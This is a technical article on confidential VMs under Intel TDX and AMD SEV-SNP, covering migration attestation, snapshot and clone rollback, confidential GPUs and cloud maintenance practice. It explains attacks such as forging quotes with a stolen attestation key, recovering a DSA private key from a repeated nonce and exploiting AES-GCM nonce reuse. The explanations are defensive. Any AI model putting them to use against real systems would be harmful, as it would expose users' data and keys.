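Under TDX, the MigTD on host A authenticates its peer by verifying a quote. An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key could write a program that imitates a MigTD and sign a quote for it. The quote would contain the approved MigTD's measurements, the patch level of a fully patched host and the hash of the attacker's own public key. It would pass the signature and policy checks, so the MigTD on host A would send the attacker the session key. The attacker could then decrypt the trust domain's memory without having a TDX host.

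The attacker would still need a migratable trust domain and enough control over host A, or over the cloud's management system, to start a migration to the false destination. But the key could come from the attacker's own server, unless the policy limits which processors may take part, so they would not have to open one in the cloud company's data center. *TEE Anchor* rightly counts physical security around hosts A and B as an obstacle to interposers, but that security does not prevent this attack.

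An attacker who wanted only the weights might not need a migration, because they could send the key server a forged quote and ask for the weights key directly. Migration would be more useful for stealing data that exists only in the running server's memory, such as users' requests. It would also be useful if the key server accepted only certain processors but the migration policy allowed others. The model server would start on an approved processor, receive its key, and then migrate to the attacker's machine.

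The same reasoning applies to an SEV-SNP migration agent that relies on attestation reports to check the agent at the other end. Requiring a minimum firmware version would not keep out an attacker with a Milan root secret, because that attacker can sign a report for any version. The agent would have to refuse Milan processors or accept only chips on an approved list. The risk is limited for now because KVM and QEMU have no documented way to migrate a VM under SEV-SNP.

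### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Chuang and colleagues report that both companies consider such physical attacks out of scope and that customers must therefore trust their cloud provider to guard the hardware. Intel also indicated that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws that Shen and Qin used, and it published a bulletin on that flaw in May 2026.

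Intel said in a notice on its community forum that it had acted against the stolen key by updating its revocation lists, so that quotes from the TEE.fail researchers' demonstration program would fail verification. To reject these forged quotes, verifiers have to download a list issued after November 9, 2025. Intel warned that one sample verification tool still accepts them because it uses an old copy of the list.

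A MigTD can have the same problem if its operator puts off updating the revocation list in its policy. The false destination in the scenario above could then still pass.

Revocation also works only for keys that Intel knows about, and a thief has no reason to disclose a stolen one. Chuang and colleagues suggest that relying parties keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure locations and refuse secrets to all others. A cloud company could add the same condition to its migration policy, since it knows which processors it owns. An attacker could not then use a key stolen elsewhere to pose as host B, although the company would have to update the list whenever it installed a new server.

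## Snapshots, clones and rolled-back state

In a migration, the destination host can be checked before it receives the memory. This isn't possible when a snapshot is taken, because the host that will resume it may not exist yet.

The hypervisor can copy a confidential VM's encrypted memory at any time. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential containers, points out that the hypervisor can't extract data from the copy without the key. The hypervisor also can't resume the copy in a new VM, which would have a different memory key. To make a usable snapshot, a trusted component has to export the memory under a key that outlasts the original VM. Most of the danger comes from how that key can be used later.

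### Why Intel leaves snapshots out

Intel's April 2026 draft lists "Image Snapshot and Jumpstart" as a use that TDX migration does not support. Unlike in a migration, the destination can be off during the export, the source can be off during the import, and the image may stay in storage indefinitely in between. Intel says this would add security requirements for the platform but doesn't list them.

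Suppose a company stores a snapshot of its model server in January, and in March Intel finds a serious flaw in a version of the TDX module that the migration policy accepted. A host running that version could still resume the snapshot in April unless someone first checked the host against a newer policy. Live migration uses tokens to keep only one copy running, but these require both hosts to take part, so a host that loads a stored snapshot can't tell whether another host has already loaded it.

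Intel suggests that the trust domain could instead restore itself from hibernation, much as a laptop does. Intel doesn't work out the details, but the key server from the example could make this fairly safe. Before shutting down, the software in the trust domain would encrypt its memory under a new key, write it to disk, and send the key and a hash of the image to the key server. To resume, the operator would start a new trust domain, and its startup code would request the key. The key server could then check the current state of the host running the new trust domain before releasing the key.

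If the key server released each key only once, nobody could resume the image twice. It would also have to delete the keys to older images whenever it received a new key. But a crash just after a key's release would make the saved state permanently unreadable. The key server would also depend on the startup code to check the image's hash, because the new trust domain's launch measurement doesn't cover the restored memory.

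### Importing the same state twice

For the same reason, Intel warns that a MigTD must never send one session key to two peers. If hosts B and C both had the key, neither host's TDX module would detect the second copy, because each module communicates only with host A.

The two imports needn't happen at the same time, because a hypervisor can keep the encrypted bundles indefinitely. A MigTD that saved the session key could presumably write it into another template a month later, so a recorded migration and a saved key together amount to a snapshot.

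Under SEV-SNP, as Paradžik and colleagues note, the hypervisor can swap a VM's pages out to disk and resume the VM later. This is reasonably safe on one host, because the firmware keeps the guest context and rejects older copies of the memory. After an export, though, the migration agent has the guest context. The firmware on host A stops the original VM, but AMD describes no way for host C's firmware to detect that host B has already imported the same record.

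The agent's own code therefore has to prevent a second import. A careful agent would keep a list of the records it had used and accept each record only once. But an agent is itself a VM, so if it keeps the list on a disk, the host could restore an older version. A cloud company could also write an agent that deliberately stores records, to offer snapshots as a service, and a customer would have to examine the agent's code to find out.

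### What repeated randomness exposes

A random number generator keeps its state in memory, so a snapshot captures that state and every copy continues from it. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed that this could break widely used software.

Ristenpart and Yilek first tested web browsers. To set up an encrypted connection, browsers at the time usually chose a random secret, encrypted it with the website's public key and derived the session keys from it. Ristenpart and Yilek opened a browser in a VM, took a snapshot and visited one server, then returned to the snapshot and visited another. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Ubuntu, unless the user moved the mouse enough to add new randomness. Chrome on Ubuntu did the same if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. The owner of the first site could therefore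 decrypt a recording of the user's connection to the second, which might be a bank.

Their attack on the Apache web server was more damaging because it revealed the server's long-term private key. Apache could sign connections with DSA, which needs a new random number k for each signature. A DSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The value of r depends on k and some public numbers, and s is

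s = (h + x·r) / k (mod q),

where h is the hash of the signed message, x is the private key and q is a public prime. If the server signs two different messages with the same k, r is also the same. An attacker can subtract one equation from the other and solve for k, then for the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) (mod q)
x = (s₁·k − h₁) / r (mod q)

Apache added the time, its process number and some memory contents to the generator before each connection, but these were often the same after a restore. Ristenpart and Yilek restored the server five times in each of six setups and compared all ten pairs of runs, looking for a repeated k. One pair with a repeated k is enough to calculate the key. With the VirtualBox hypervisor, every pair had one. The VM synchronized its clock only after Apache had begun answering connections. With VMware, between zero and six of the ten pairs had a repeated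 k, depending on the setup.

These attacks are mostly out of date, but their cause isn't specific to browsers or Apache. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which Linux's random number generator produced the same bits after every resume from one snapshot. In an ordinary cloud, this would typically be an accident, but a confidential VM has to withstand a hypervisor that can snapshot it at the worst moment and resume that snapshot as often as an attack requires.

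### Two clones, one nonce

Clones can also reveal data when no random numbers are involved. AES-GCM requires a nonce, a starting value that must never repeat under the same key, and many programs generate it with a counter.

Suppose the model server encrypts each prompt before writing it to a log on the host's disk. It always uses the same key, and its nonce is a counter in memory. Someone takes a snapshot when the counter is at 5,000 and resumes two clones from it. Each clone encrypts its next prompt with nonce 5,001.

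AES-GCM turns the key and the nonce into a stream of bytes, the keystream, and combines it with the message using XOR. This operation compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. XORing with the same bytes twice restores the original. Here, the attacker poses as a customer and sends "weather" to clone 1, while a real customer sends "divorce" to clone 2:

| | Clone 1 | Clone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | weather | divorce |
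| Prompt as bytes | 77 65 61 74 68 65 72 | 64 69 76 6f 72 63 65 |
| Keystream | 9c 3b e1 07 5a d4 88 | 9c 3b e1 07 5a d4 88 |
| Encrypted log entry | eb 5e 80 73 32 b1 fa | f8 52 97 68 28 b7 ed |

The attacker can read the last row from the disk. XORing its two entries cancels the keystream and leaves 13 0c 17 1b 1a 06 17, which is the XOR of the two prompts. The attacker then XORs this with "weather" and gets "divorce". A longer prompt from the attacker would expose a longer one from the customer. Even an observer who knew neither prompt would see a zero wherever both had the same letter in the same position, and could often guess more from the patterns of ordinary language.

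The attacker can also forge log entries. AES-GCM calculates the authentication tag using a secret number H, which stays the same for every message under one key. For a message this short with no additional data, the tag is

T = C·H² + L·H + M,

where C is the encrypted message, L is its length and M is a mask derived from the key and nonce. Addition here means XOR. The clones' messages have the same L and M, so adding the two tags gives

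T₁ + T₂ = (C₁ + C₂)·H².

H is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution in AES-GCM's arithmetic. Longer messages can give a few candidates for H, which the attacker can test. Knowing H, the attacker can alter any log entry and calculate a valid tag for it. The AES key remains secret, so prompts encrypted under nonces that didn't repeat stay private.

Under SEV-SNP, importing the same record twice would produce two VMs with the same message key and counter, which could affect their messages to the firmware. Paradžik and colleagues' model produced such a pair of VMs when the adversary could replay messages between agents.

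### Limits that start again

Suppose a confidential VM allows ten guesses at a password and counts them in memory. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and can restore snapshots could make ten guesses, return the VM to its earlier state and make ten more. If the VM could sign payments of up to $1,000 a day, the attacker could get around the limit by rolling it back after each $1,000, or by running two clones that each sign $1,000 in payments.

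A rollback also restores revoked permissions. If an administrator revokes an employee's access key on Tuesday, a VM restored from Monday's snapshot will still accept it. The restored VM will also lack any security patches installed since then. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) warns that restoring valid but outdated state can bring back flaws that have already been fixed.

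Both clones of the model server would have the private key that matches the public key in the 09:00 report, along with any certificates and access tokens in memory. A customer connecting to either clone would see the expected identity.

A new attestation report might not show a customer that a VM has been cloned. According to *The Quantum State Continuity Problem and Temporal Enforcement Against Fork Attacks* (2026), clones that share an authenticated history can each sign correctly and pass attestation, so a verifier can't tell them apart. Asking for a random number in the report proves only that the report is new, because any of the clones can include the number.

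Evidence that a VM has moved doesn't show whether it was cloned or migrated. Under SEV-SNP, for example, two clones would have different report IDs, but so would one VM before and after a normal migration. To recognize a clone, the key server would need to know that the first VM was still running.

### Fast starts inside one confidential VM

Ordinary clouds clone VMs deliberately, particularly for serverless computing, where a customer uploads a small function and the cloud runs it on demand. *Aquifer* (2026) describes how these clouds start new small VMs from a memory snapshot instead of booting each one.

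Confidential VMs would benefit even more from this because they boot slowly. The delay matters for serverless functions, many of which run for only a few seconds. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier measurements of boot times up to 231% longer under SEV-SNP and 394% longer under TDX. *Reducio* (Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) lists a boot time of 6.8 seconds for a confidential VM run by the container system Kata, and a third of a second for a stripped-down version.

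Several recent designs avoid exporting a snapshot by making copies inside a confidential VM that is already running. Wallet, CoFunc and Reducio all prepare a zygote, a snapshot of a process that has loaded and measured its language runtime and libraries. When someone calls a function, the system creates a new process that shares the zygote's memory and copies a page only when writing to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues give startup times of 10.3 milliseconds for Wallet, under 15 for CoFunc and 10 for Reducio.

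The zygote stays in the VM's protected memory, so the host can't store it and resume it later. The remaining danger comes from software inside the VM. In Reducio, the cloud company controls the VM's operating system, so a small security monitor supervises the copying. The operating system must declare which pages it will give the new process, and the monitor stops both processes if the declaration is missing or wrong.

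Zygotes take up a lot of memory. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured about 5.15 gibibytes for 21 of them, and a large service might need tens of thousands. Reducio saves memory by preparing some zygotes only partly, for example by loading just the language runtime, and by predicting which functions customers will call. It used 64% less memory on average than earlier designs.

The new processes still start with identical memory, so a random number generator initialized before the zygote was created could produce the same numbers in each one. This is easier to fix than in a VM snapshot, because trusted software takes part in the copying and could supply new randomness. But zygotes don't help an operator who needs to restart host A, because they disappear with the VM. Reducio also assumes that functions run only on CPUs.

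### Old disks and saved virtual TPMs

Cloud companies offer disk snapshots and backups of confidential VMs. Microsoft's instructions for restoring a confidential VM from Azure Backup, for instance, include granting access to the disk's encryption key. A disk snapshot does not include the contents of the VM's memory, so the VM has to boot from it. Ristenpart and Yilek did not test disk snapshots but thought their attacks would not work against VMs booted from them.

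A restored disk brings back old files, and disk encryption doesn't prevent this. *CVM-Store* (2026) points out that a host can replay an older disk state whose authentication tags are still valid.

The attestation report may also look the same as before. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of confidential VMs in public clouds, notes that the launch measurement under SEV-SNP typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first code the VM runs. A VM could therefore boot last year's operating system from an old disk without changing the measurement. An added option called measured direct boot extends the measurement to the operating system's kernel, but still doesn't show whether the data on the disk is current.

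A key server may not detect an old disk either. At the 2026 All Systems Go! conference, Red Hat engineer Matias Vara Larsen presented a system in which a key broker verifies the VM and then releases the same disk key at every boot. Microsoft's *Extending confidential computing protection to your data disks* describes a similar service for Azure, which was in private preview in November 2026. Neither description mentions a check for old copies. If the same key opens both today's disk and last month's copy, verifying the VM doesn't show which disk it will use.

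The virtual TPM needs particular care. A TPM is a security chip that stores keys and counters and records which software a computer has booted. A virtual TPM does the same for a VM in software, and must save its state between boots. According to Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs*, Azure saves this state on a separate encrypted disk of several megabytes, which also contains firmware state.

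Software inside the VM might use a TPM counter to recognize outdated files. If the host restores old copies of both the files and the TPM's disk, the counter goes back too, and the files look current. Ubuntu's developers discuss the need to protect saved TPM files from rollback, and offer a virtual TPM without saved state for Ubuntu confidential VMs on Azure. The host then has no old TPM state to restore, but the TPM can't preserve keys or counters across a restart.

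### Noticing a restore

Many hypervisors give each VM a generation identifier, a 128-bit number that changes when the hypervisor starts the VM from a snapshot. Linux adds new randomness to its random number generator when the identifier changes. This helps prevent accidental reuse of randomness, but a hostile hypervisor controls the identifier and can leave it unchanged when resuming two clones. Even with an honest hypervisor, a program might use old randomness before the VM responds to the change, much as Apache answered connections before the clock had synchronized.

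A trusted component could supply the identifier instead. Under SEV-SNP, a VM could occasionally request an attestation report and compare its own report ID with the last one it saw. If the ID had changed, the VM could add new randomness and replace its keys. It would also do this after an ordinary migration, which would be harmless. A VM that restored itself from hibernation could replace its keys immediately, because its own startup code would have restored the image.

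New randomness should come from outside the snapshot, for example from the processor's hardware generator. Ristenpart and Yilek also proposed changing cryptographic software to use hedging, which reduces the damage from repeated randomness. Hedging mixes each random number with the message and other inputs, so different messages get different values even if the random number repeats. This protects DSA signatures from forgery when randomness repeats, but encryption can still reveal that two messages are identical. Hedging does little when software creates long-term keys, because there are usually no other inputs to mix in, and it can't restore a spending limit.

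Replacing keys has limits too. If both clones requested a new certificate from the key server, both might get one. The key server also has to revoke the old keys, or a clone that never replaced them could keep using them.

### Counters and single-instance services

A VM can detect old state by numbering each saved version and recording the latest number in a counter that the host can't turn back. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a design for small devices that keeps the latest version number of each protected program in encrypted permanent memory, so an attacker can't reinstall an old, vulnerable version to get at the program's data.

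Owners sometimes have good reason to restore an earlier state, for example after a faulty update. The design in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) lets them do so by saving the old contents as a new version with a higher counter value. The original backup remains invalid, so an attacker can't use it to undo later changes unnoticed.

The VM can't update its disk and an external counter at the same moment. If it increments the counter first and then loses power, no version on disk matches the counter, and the VM may not start. If it writes to the disk first, a hostile host can stop it before it increments the counter and restore the previous version. Frequent counter updates also slow the VM, so a counter is better for tracking changes to a daily spending limit than every change in memory.

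A counter may also fail to stop clones. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) examines programs protected by Intel SGX, an older technology that isolates one program instead of a whole VM. In one attack, the attacker starts two copies of a database from its latest saved state, so both pass the counter check. A client then stores a new value in one copy, and the attacker sends the client's next request to the other, which returns the old value. The attack worked against the program BI-SGX even after a counter had been added to prevent an earlier version of the attack.

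To stop clones, the owner needs a service outside the host that admits only one instance at a time. Both clones have the VM's private key, so the service can't use it to tell them apart, but it could give the VM a new random token at each contact and cancel the previous one. The first clone to make contact would get the new token, and when the second presented the old token, the service would detect that a copy existed and could block both until the owner investigated.

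If the VM contacted the service every ten minutes, two clones could run side by side for up to ten minutes, and a clone that never made contact could keep using any secrets already in its memory. Customers could check with the service before trusting the VM, but this would delay every connection. The service also has to be available and protect its own records from rollback. The owner could run it on a separate cloud, so that one hostile operator couldn't restore old versions of both the VM and the service's records.

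### Azure's local sealing

A VM can't use an outside service when an outage cuts the connection between them. Microsoft announced a preview of local sealing in *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*, published on November 18, 2026. The feature lets a confidential VM restore its encrypted state and restart during a data center outage without contacting attestation or key-management services.

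Microsoft doesn't mention rollback in the announcement or explain where the key comes from. *Support stateless CVM mode with hardware sealing policy* (Shih, 2026), a code change proposed for Microsoft's open-source VM software, may give some idea, though Microsoft has not linked it to the Azure feature. The change uses a hardware-derived key to protect the encryption key for the disk that holds the VM's TPM and firmware state. The operator can tie access to a hash of the VM's software or to the software's signer.

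Under the hash policy, changed software can't unlock the old state, which makes updates harder. The signer policy avoids this, but it might let an older version from the same signer unlock newer state. The software replaces the disk encryption key at every boot. That alone probably wouldn't stop a rollback, because an old copy of the disk would still contain its own protected key, and the hardware could derive the key needed to unlock it. Shih's proposal doesn't mention a counter that would reject the old copy.

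Two VMs can derive the same key from hardware. A developer reported on the mailing list of libvirt, a program for managing VMs, that a second SEV-SNP VM booting the same image could derive the first one's disk key. A sealing system can avoid this by including in the derivation a value that is unique to each VM and that the host can't copy or choose.

A key server that releases the same key at every boot may be no better than local sealing at stopping disk rollback, but a key server could at least count restarts, compare disk versions or refuse a host with newly discovered flaws. With local sealing, nobody outside the host makes those checks, and a hostile operator might be able to fake an outage to avoid the key server. Restoring last week's disk may do little harm to a model server that only reads its weights. If a VM stores spending limits or a list of revoked keys, its owner should find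 out how local sealing rejects old state before turning it on.

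## Confidential GPU jobs and how clouds maintain the hosts under them

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the weights in their own memory. SEV-SNP and TDX protect the CPU and the server's main memory, so the GPU needs separate protection. NVIDIA introduced this with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. According to Microsoft, it protects the weights and the calculations that use them from the hypervisor and the cloud operator.

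Microsoft Azure offers confidential GPU VMs in its NCCads H100 v5 series. Each VM runs under SEV-SNP with an H100 attached, and the protection covers the VM, the GPU's memory and the channel between them. The protection helps keep the owner's model secret but makes the VM harder to move.

### What ties a GPU to one host

The processor's attestation report identifies the processor and its firmware but doesn't cover the GPU. The GPU has to supply separate signed evidence of its identity, firmware and settings, and the relying party has to check both.

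The number of checks grows with the number of GPUs. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes a demonstration with four of NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs, in which the verifier needed six pieces of evidence, one for the platform's firmware, one for the customer's operating system kernel, and one from each GPU about itself. The verifier checked that the signatures were valid, that the evidence was fresh, and that the firmware and kernel evidence belonged together. It then compared the GPUs' measurements with NVIDIA's known-good values and checked that all four were in the right mode. The software loaded a model with 397 billion parameters and spread it over the four GPUs only after these checks had passed.

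The customer in this demonstration rented a whole machine and ran an operating system directly on it, and the verifier ran locally. A key server elsewhere would have to receive and check the evidence before releasing the weights key. The checks for a VM with several GPUs would still be much the same.

Suppose the hypervisor moved the model server and its main memory from host A to host B. Host B's GPU is a different device, so the evidence the key server checked at 09:00 would not cover it. The protected channel runs between the VM and host A's GPU, and only the VM's end would move. The weights would remain in host A's GPU memory. Intel's list of what the TDX module migrates doesn't include the contents of a GPU.

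The server could reload the weights from disk. However, the GPU also holds intermediate results for requests in progress, and if the server has no other copy of those, it would have to reprocess the users' prompts from the beginning.

### Moving a trust domain with a device attached

A device normally can't access a trust domain's private memory, so software must copy the data through a shared buffer. TDX Connect is Intel's extension for giving a verified device direct access. *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud* (Schwiger, 2026) reported that Intel was still developing it in June 2026. That November, Microsoft demonstrated a network device connected to a confidential VM through TDISP, a protocol for attaching verified devices, on Intel's sixth-generation Xeon processors. Azure ties such a device's configuration and access rules to the VM's launch measurement.

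Intel's April 2026 draft on migration already includes rules for these devices. A device can stay attached during the first rounds of copying. It may write to the trust domain's memory while attached, so the TDX module has to track the pages the device changes and have the hypervisor send them again. The hypervisor must detach every device before it pauses the trust domain on host A.

The hypervisor must also send all of the trust domain's private memory before it can get the start token, and it can't use post-copy, in which the processor sometimes has to wait for a missing page. Intel may rule out post-copy because many devices probably can't wait in this way. Without it, the operator can't shorten the pause by leaving the busiest pages until later.

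For a model server, losing the GPU would matter more than the length of the pause. Even if the VM paused for less than a second, users could wait minutes, because the server couldn't answer requests until it had verified a GPU on host B and loaded the weights onto it. Software could copy the GPU's contents into main memory before the GPU was detached, but the hypervisor would then have to transfer that memory too.

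Detaching the GPU has one advantage for the owner. An ordinary trust domain usually can't detect that it has moved, but software that loses its GPU and receives another will detect the change. It could then request a new check from the key server before loading anything onto the new GPU. By then, though, everything in main memory would already be on host B, perhaps including the weights key.

### Maintenance on Google Cloud

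A cloud may not use the migration support its hardware offers. Google live-migrates some confidential VMs, but only those that use AMD's original SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's defenses against a malicious hypervisor. This feature became generally available in February 2024, according to Google Cloud's release notes. Google Cloud says the hardware keeps memory pages encrypted during the transfer.

Google Cloud requires all other confidential VMs to stop during host maintenance. By default, it restarts them once the maintenance is complete. The following table shows the documented practice in late 2026:

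| Confidential VM on Google Cloud | Generally available since | Migrates live | Notice before a stop | What survives maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV on N2D machines with a Milan processor, created after January 15, 2024 | February 2024, for live migration | Yes | Doesn't normally stop | Memory and disks |
| SEV on C3D machines | September 2024 | Google's pages disagree | 7 days, if it stops | Memory and disks, or only saved data |
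| SEV on C2D machines | Date not listed here | No | None | Saved data |
| SEV-SNP on N2D machines | June 2024 | No | 1 hour | Saved data |
| TDX on C3 machines | September 2024 | No | 7 days | Saved data |
| TDX on C4 machines | In preview | No | 7 days | Saved data |

Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists SEV machines on C3D as able to migrate live, but a version of the confidential VM page lists them among the machines that stop. A customer with one of these machines can easily test which happens, because Google lets customers simulate a maintenance event.

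A program inside the VM has to poll Google's metadata server to learn about a stop in advance. The server returns "NONE" if nothing is planned. The cloud operator controls this server, so a confidential VM can't trust the response. A false warning could make a job save its work and stop for no reason, but the operator can already stop the VM at any time.

Customers who reserve a whole physical server can choose a four-hour window for its maintenance. According to Google Cloud, a confidential VM that can't migrate will restart either on another server or on the same one after maintenance, depending on the customer's settings. Restarting on the same server suits an owner who has approved that machine, but the owner still needs a new attestation report because the operator may have changed the firmware.

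Customers may also get live migration without asking for it. Google's managed container service can use confidential VMs, and its existing SEV clusters on N2D machines gain live migration automatically when the customer upgrades to a version that supports it. An owner who wants to forbid migration should check after each upgrade whether it has been enabled.

### Maintenance on Azure

For a long time, Azure did not offer live migration for confidential VMs, and an older version of Microsoft's general page lists the feature as unsupported. Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* notes that critical patches often required a full restart, which interrupted customers repeatedly over a year.

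At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft announced live migration for confidential VMs that use TDX. Azure first checks that the VM and its current host are suitable, then that the destination meets "all security and policy requirements", according to Petri's summary. After these checks, the process resembles the ordinary TDX transfer. It isn't clear who writes the requirements, but under Intel's design guide it would mostly be the cloud company.

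| Azure series | Protection | Live migration |
|---|---|---|
| DCasv5, ECasv5 | SEV-SNP on Milan | Listed as unsupported before the 2026 announcement |
| ECasv6 | SEV-SNP on Genoa | Unsupported |
| DCasv7, ECasv7 (limited preview, November 2026) | SEV-SNP on Turin | Outside the 2026 announcement |
| DCesv6, DCedsv6, ECesv6, ECedsv6 | TDX on fifth-generation Xeon | Announced in 2026 |
| NCCads H100 v5 | SEV-SNP on fourth-generation EPYC, with an H100 GPU | Outside the 2026 announcement |

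Microsoft's *ecasv6 series* also rules out memory-preserving updates, in which a cloud updates the host while keeping the VM's memory in place. Owners of these VMs should therefore plan for restarts, which erase the contents of memory but can leave the disks intact.

How widely Azure uses live migration is unclear. In June 2026, Schwiger reported that Microsoft was rolling it out to all four TDX series. A Microsoft session at the CC Summit (2026) that month demonstrated it live but still presented it as upcoming. In November, Microsoft listed improvements to the same four series but did not mention live migration. Owners can get a better answer for their own VM by checking the migratable attribute in its attestation report.

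The session also promoted live migration as a help during "unexpected hardware events". However, live migration requires both hosts to be running, so it can't rescue a VM from a host that has already crashed. Even a job that can migrate therefore needs another way to recover its work after a crash.

### Confidential VMs with GPUs

On Google Cloud, a VM with a GPU has to stop for maintenance whether or not it is confidential. The customer can only choose whether it restarts afterwards. A confidential VM with a GPU would therefore still have to stop even if Google introduced live migration for TDX.

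Azure's NCCads H100 v5 series uses SEV-SNP, so Microsoft's announcement, which covers only TDX, does not apply to it. The CC Summit session described confidential GPUs as an area for future investment but included no commitment to migrate them.

On the Rubin machines that Microsoft previewed in November, the customer runs the host's operating system and has to trust it, so the design has no separate cloud hypervisor to copy a VM's memory. Google says its own bare-metal machines, which also give customers direct use of the hardware, can't be migrated live. Microsoft may maintain its preview machines differently, but anyone planning a long job on them should ask about maintenance before starting.

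### Restarting a job on another host

A job that can't migrate live can save its work, stop and resume on another host. This takes longer than live migration, but the relying party can check the new host before any secrets reach it.

After receiving notice of maintenance, a model server stops taking new requests and finishes those in progress. A training job finishes its current step, because its state is simplest to save between steps. If the notice is too short for this, the program has to abandon some work.

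The model server has little else to save, because its encrypted weights are already in storage. A training job has to write a checkpoint, a file with everything it needs to continue. This includes the current weights, the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generators. The program copies these from the GPUs into the VM's memory, encrypts them there and writes them to storage. It should use a key from the owner's key server, because a key managed only by the cloud could let the operator read the model.

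The program should also send the checkpoint's number and hash to the key server, so that a hostile host can't later substitute an older checkpoint (rollback). The program should shut down only after the key server confirms receipt. If the confirmation never arrives, the job can keep running until the operator stops it.

When the VM stops, it loses the contents of its memory and of the GPU. The operator then starts a new VM from the same software image, either on host B, or on host A after the maintenance. The new VM generates a new key pair, collects evidence from the processor and every GPU, and sends the evidence to the key server.

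At this step, the key server can refuse the new host. It can check the firmware versions against its current rules rather than those from the day the job first started. If the processor's microcode is too old or a GPU isn't in confidential mode, the server withholds the keys, and host B has only encrypted files.

If the host passes, the key server releases the keys for the weights and the latest checkpoint. The program decrypts both, loads them onto the GPUs and resumes. For a training job, the key server should also issue a new key for later checkpoints, so that someone who broke into host A and copied the old key can't read them.

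On Azure, the owner can use Microsoft's own services for these steps. Microsoft describes how Azure Attestation checks the VM and a key-management service, Managed HSM, can withhold keys until the check succeeds. The owner has to configure that release policy and make sure that some part of the process also checks the GPU, for example by having the measured software in the VM verify it and stop if the check fails.

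If a host is refused after the old VM has shut down, the job has to wait for another host. An owner who can pay for two machines for a few minutes can avoid this by starting the new VM first. The key server checks host B while the job is still running on host A, and only then tells the job to write its last checkpoint. It must not release the checkpoint's key to host B until the job on host A has stopped, or both hosts could continue the job from the same state.

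A gateway may queue requests that arrive during a restart, and Microsoft warns that gateways, logs and caches can be outside the protected environment. Users can encrypt their requests so that only the VM can read them, but the new VM has a different key, so their software has to check the new VM's attestation report and encrypt the waiting requests again.

### How long a stop takes

How much a restart costs depends on the job and on whether the stop was planned. The following example uses the model from Microsoft's demonstration, with 397 billion parameters at one byte each, or about 400 gigabytes. It assumes that the VM reads from storage at 4 gigabytes per second, the maximum that Microsoft lists for its TDX series. Loading the weights then takes 100 seconds. The other times are round numbers chosen for the example:

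| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the VM | 120 seconds |
| Attest the processor and GPUs, and receive the keys | 20 seconds |
| Load the weights | 100 seconds |
| Prepare the model and test it | 60 seconds |
| Total | 300 seconds |

Suppose the company has only one model server. If the stop is planned and another host is free, the server spends one minute finishing its requests and five minutes restarting. Users wait six minutes, but no request fails midway. If the VM instead has to wait for host A to finish an hour of maintenance, which is closer to Google's default, the outage lasts 66 minutes.

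If host A crashes, Google by default waits 330 seconds before it tries to restart the unresponsive VM. The outage then lasts 630 seconds (10.5 minutes), and every request in progress fails. Customers can reduce the wait to 90 seconds, which would shorten the outage to 390 seconds (6.5 minutes).

With enough notice, a company with a single server can avoid an outage by starting a replacement before the server goes down. In this example, it needs a little over five minutes' notice. Google's one-hour notice for SEV-SNP is more than enough if a suitable machine is available. A C2D machine gets no notice, so its owner has to treat every maintenance event like a crash.

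Now suppose the company has four servers on separate hosts, each 60% busy. If one stops, the other three can take over its work, and each will be 80% busy. Users don't notice a planned stop. After a crash, about a quarter of the requests in progress fail, and new ones go to the remaining servers as soon as the company's software detects the problem. The missing server still takes ten and a half minutes to return, but this matters much less. Having four servers would not help if the operator put them all on one host or stopped all their hosts at once.

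A training job can lose more when it is interrupted. Suppose its checkpoint is 1,200 gigabytes and takes 300 seconds to write and another 300 to load. A restart then takes 500 seconds. The job runs for an hour, stops for 300 seconds to write a checkpoint, and repeats.

For a planned stop, the job needs perhaps 20 seconds to finish its step, 300 to write a checkpoint and 500 to restart, or just under 14 minutes in total. After a crash, it needs 330 seconds before the restart begins and 500 to restart. It also loses the work done since the last complete checkpoint, which could be up to 65 minutes' worth and averages half that. The total time lost to a crash is therefore about 46 minutes on average and 79 at worst.

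| | Planned stop | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| One model server | 6 minutes offline, no failed requests | 10.5 minutes offline, all requests in progress fail |
| One model server, replacement started early | No outage | Not possible |
| Four model servers | No outage | No full outage, about a quarter of requests in progress fail |
| Training job | 14 minutes lost | 46 minutes lost on average |

More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss after a crash but take up more time themselves. If C is the time to write a checkpoint, T the working time between checkpoints and M the average time between crashes, the share of time lost to both is roughly

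C/T + T/(2M).

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM).

If each host crashes once every 100 days on average, a job that uses 100 hosts will be interrupted about once a day, or every 1,440 minutes. If a checkpoint takes 5 minutes to write (C = 5), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes, and the job loses about 8% of its time to checkpoints and repeated work. On a single host, the best interval would be 20 hours and the job would lose less than 1% of its time. Planned stops don't change the calculation as long as the job has time to write a checkpoint first.

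Attestation takes only 20 seconds of any of these restarts. Even if it took ten times as long, the single server would be offline for nine minutes instead of six. Loading the weights and starting the VM add more to the downtime, so an owner has little reason to skip attestation to save time.

Judging by these numbers, live migration would help GPU jobs less than other jobs. Under Intel's rules for attached devices, the model server would avoid the two minutes it takes to start a VM, but it would still have to attest new GPUs, load the weights and prepare the model, which takes 180 seconds in the example. Copying the weights through main memory might shorten this, though the server would still have to move 400 gigabytes onto the new GPUs.

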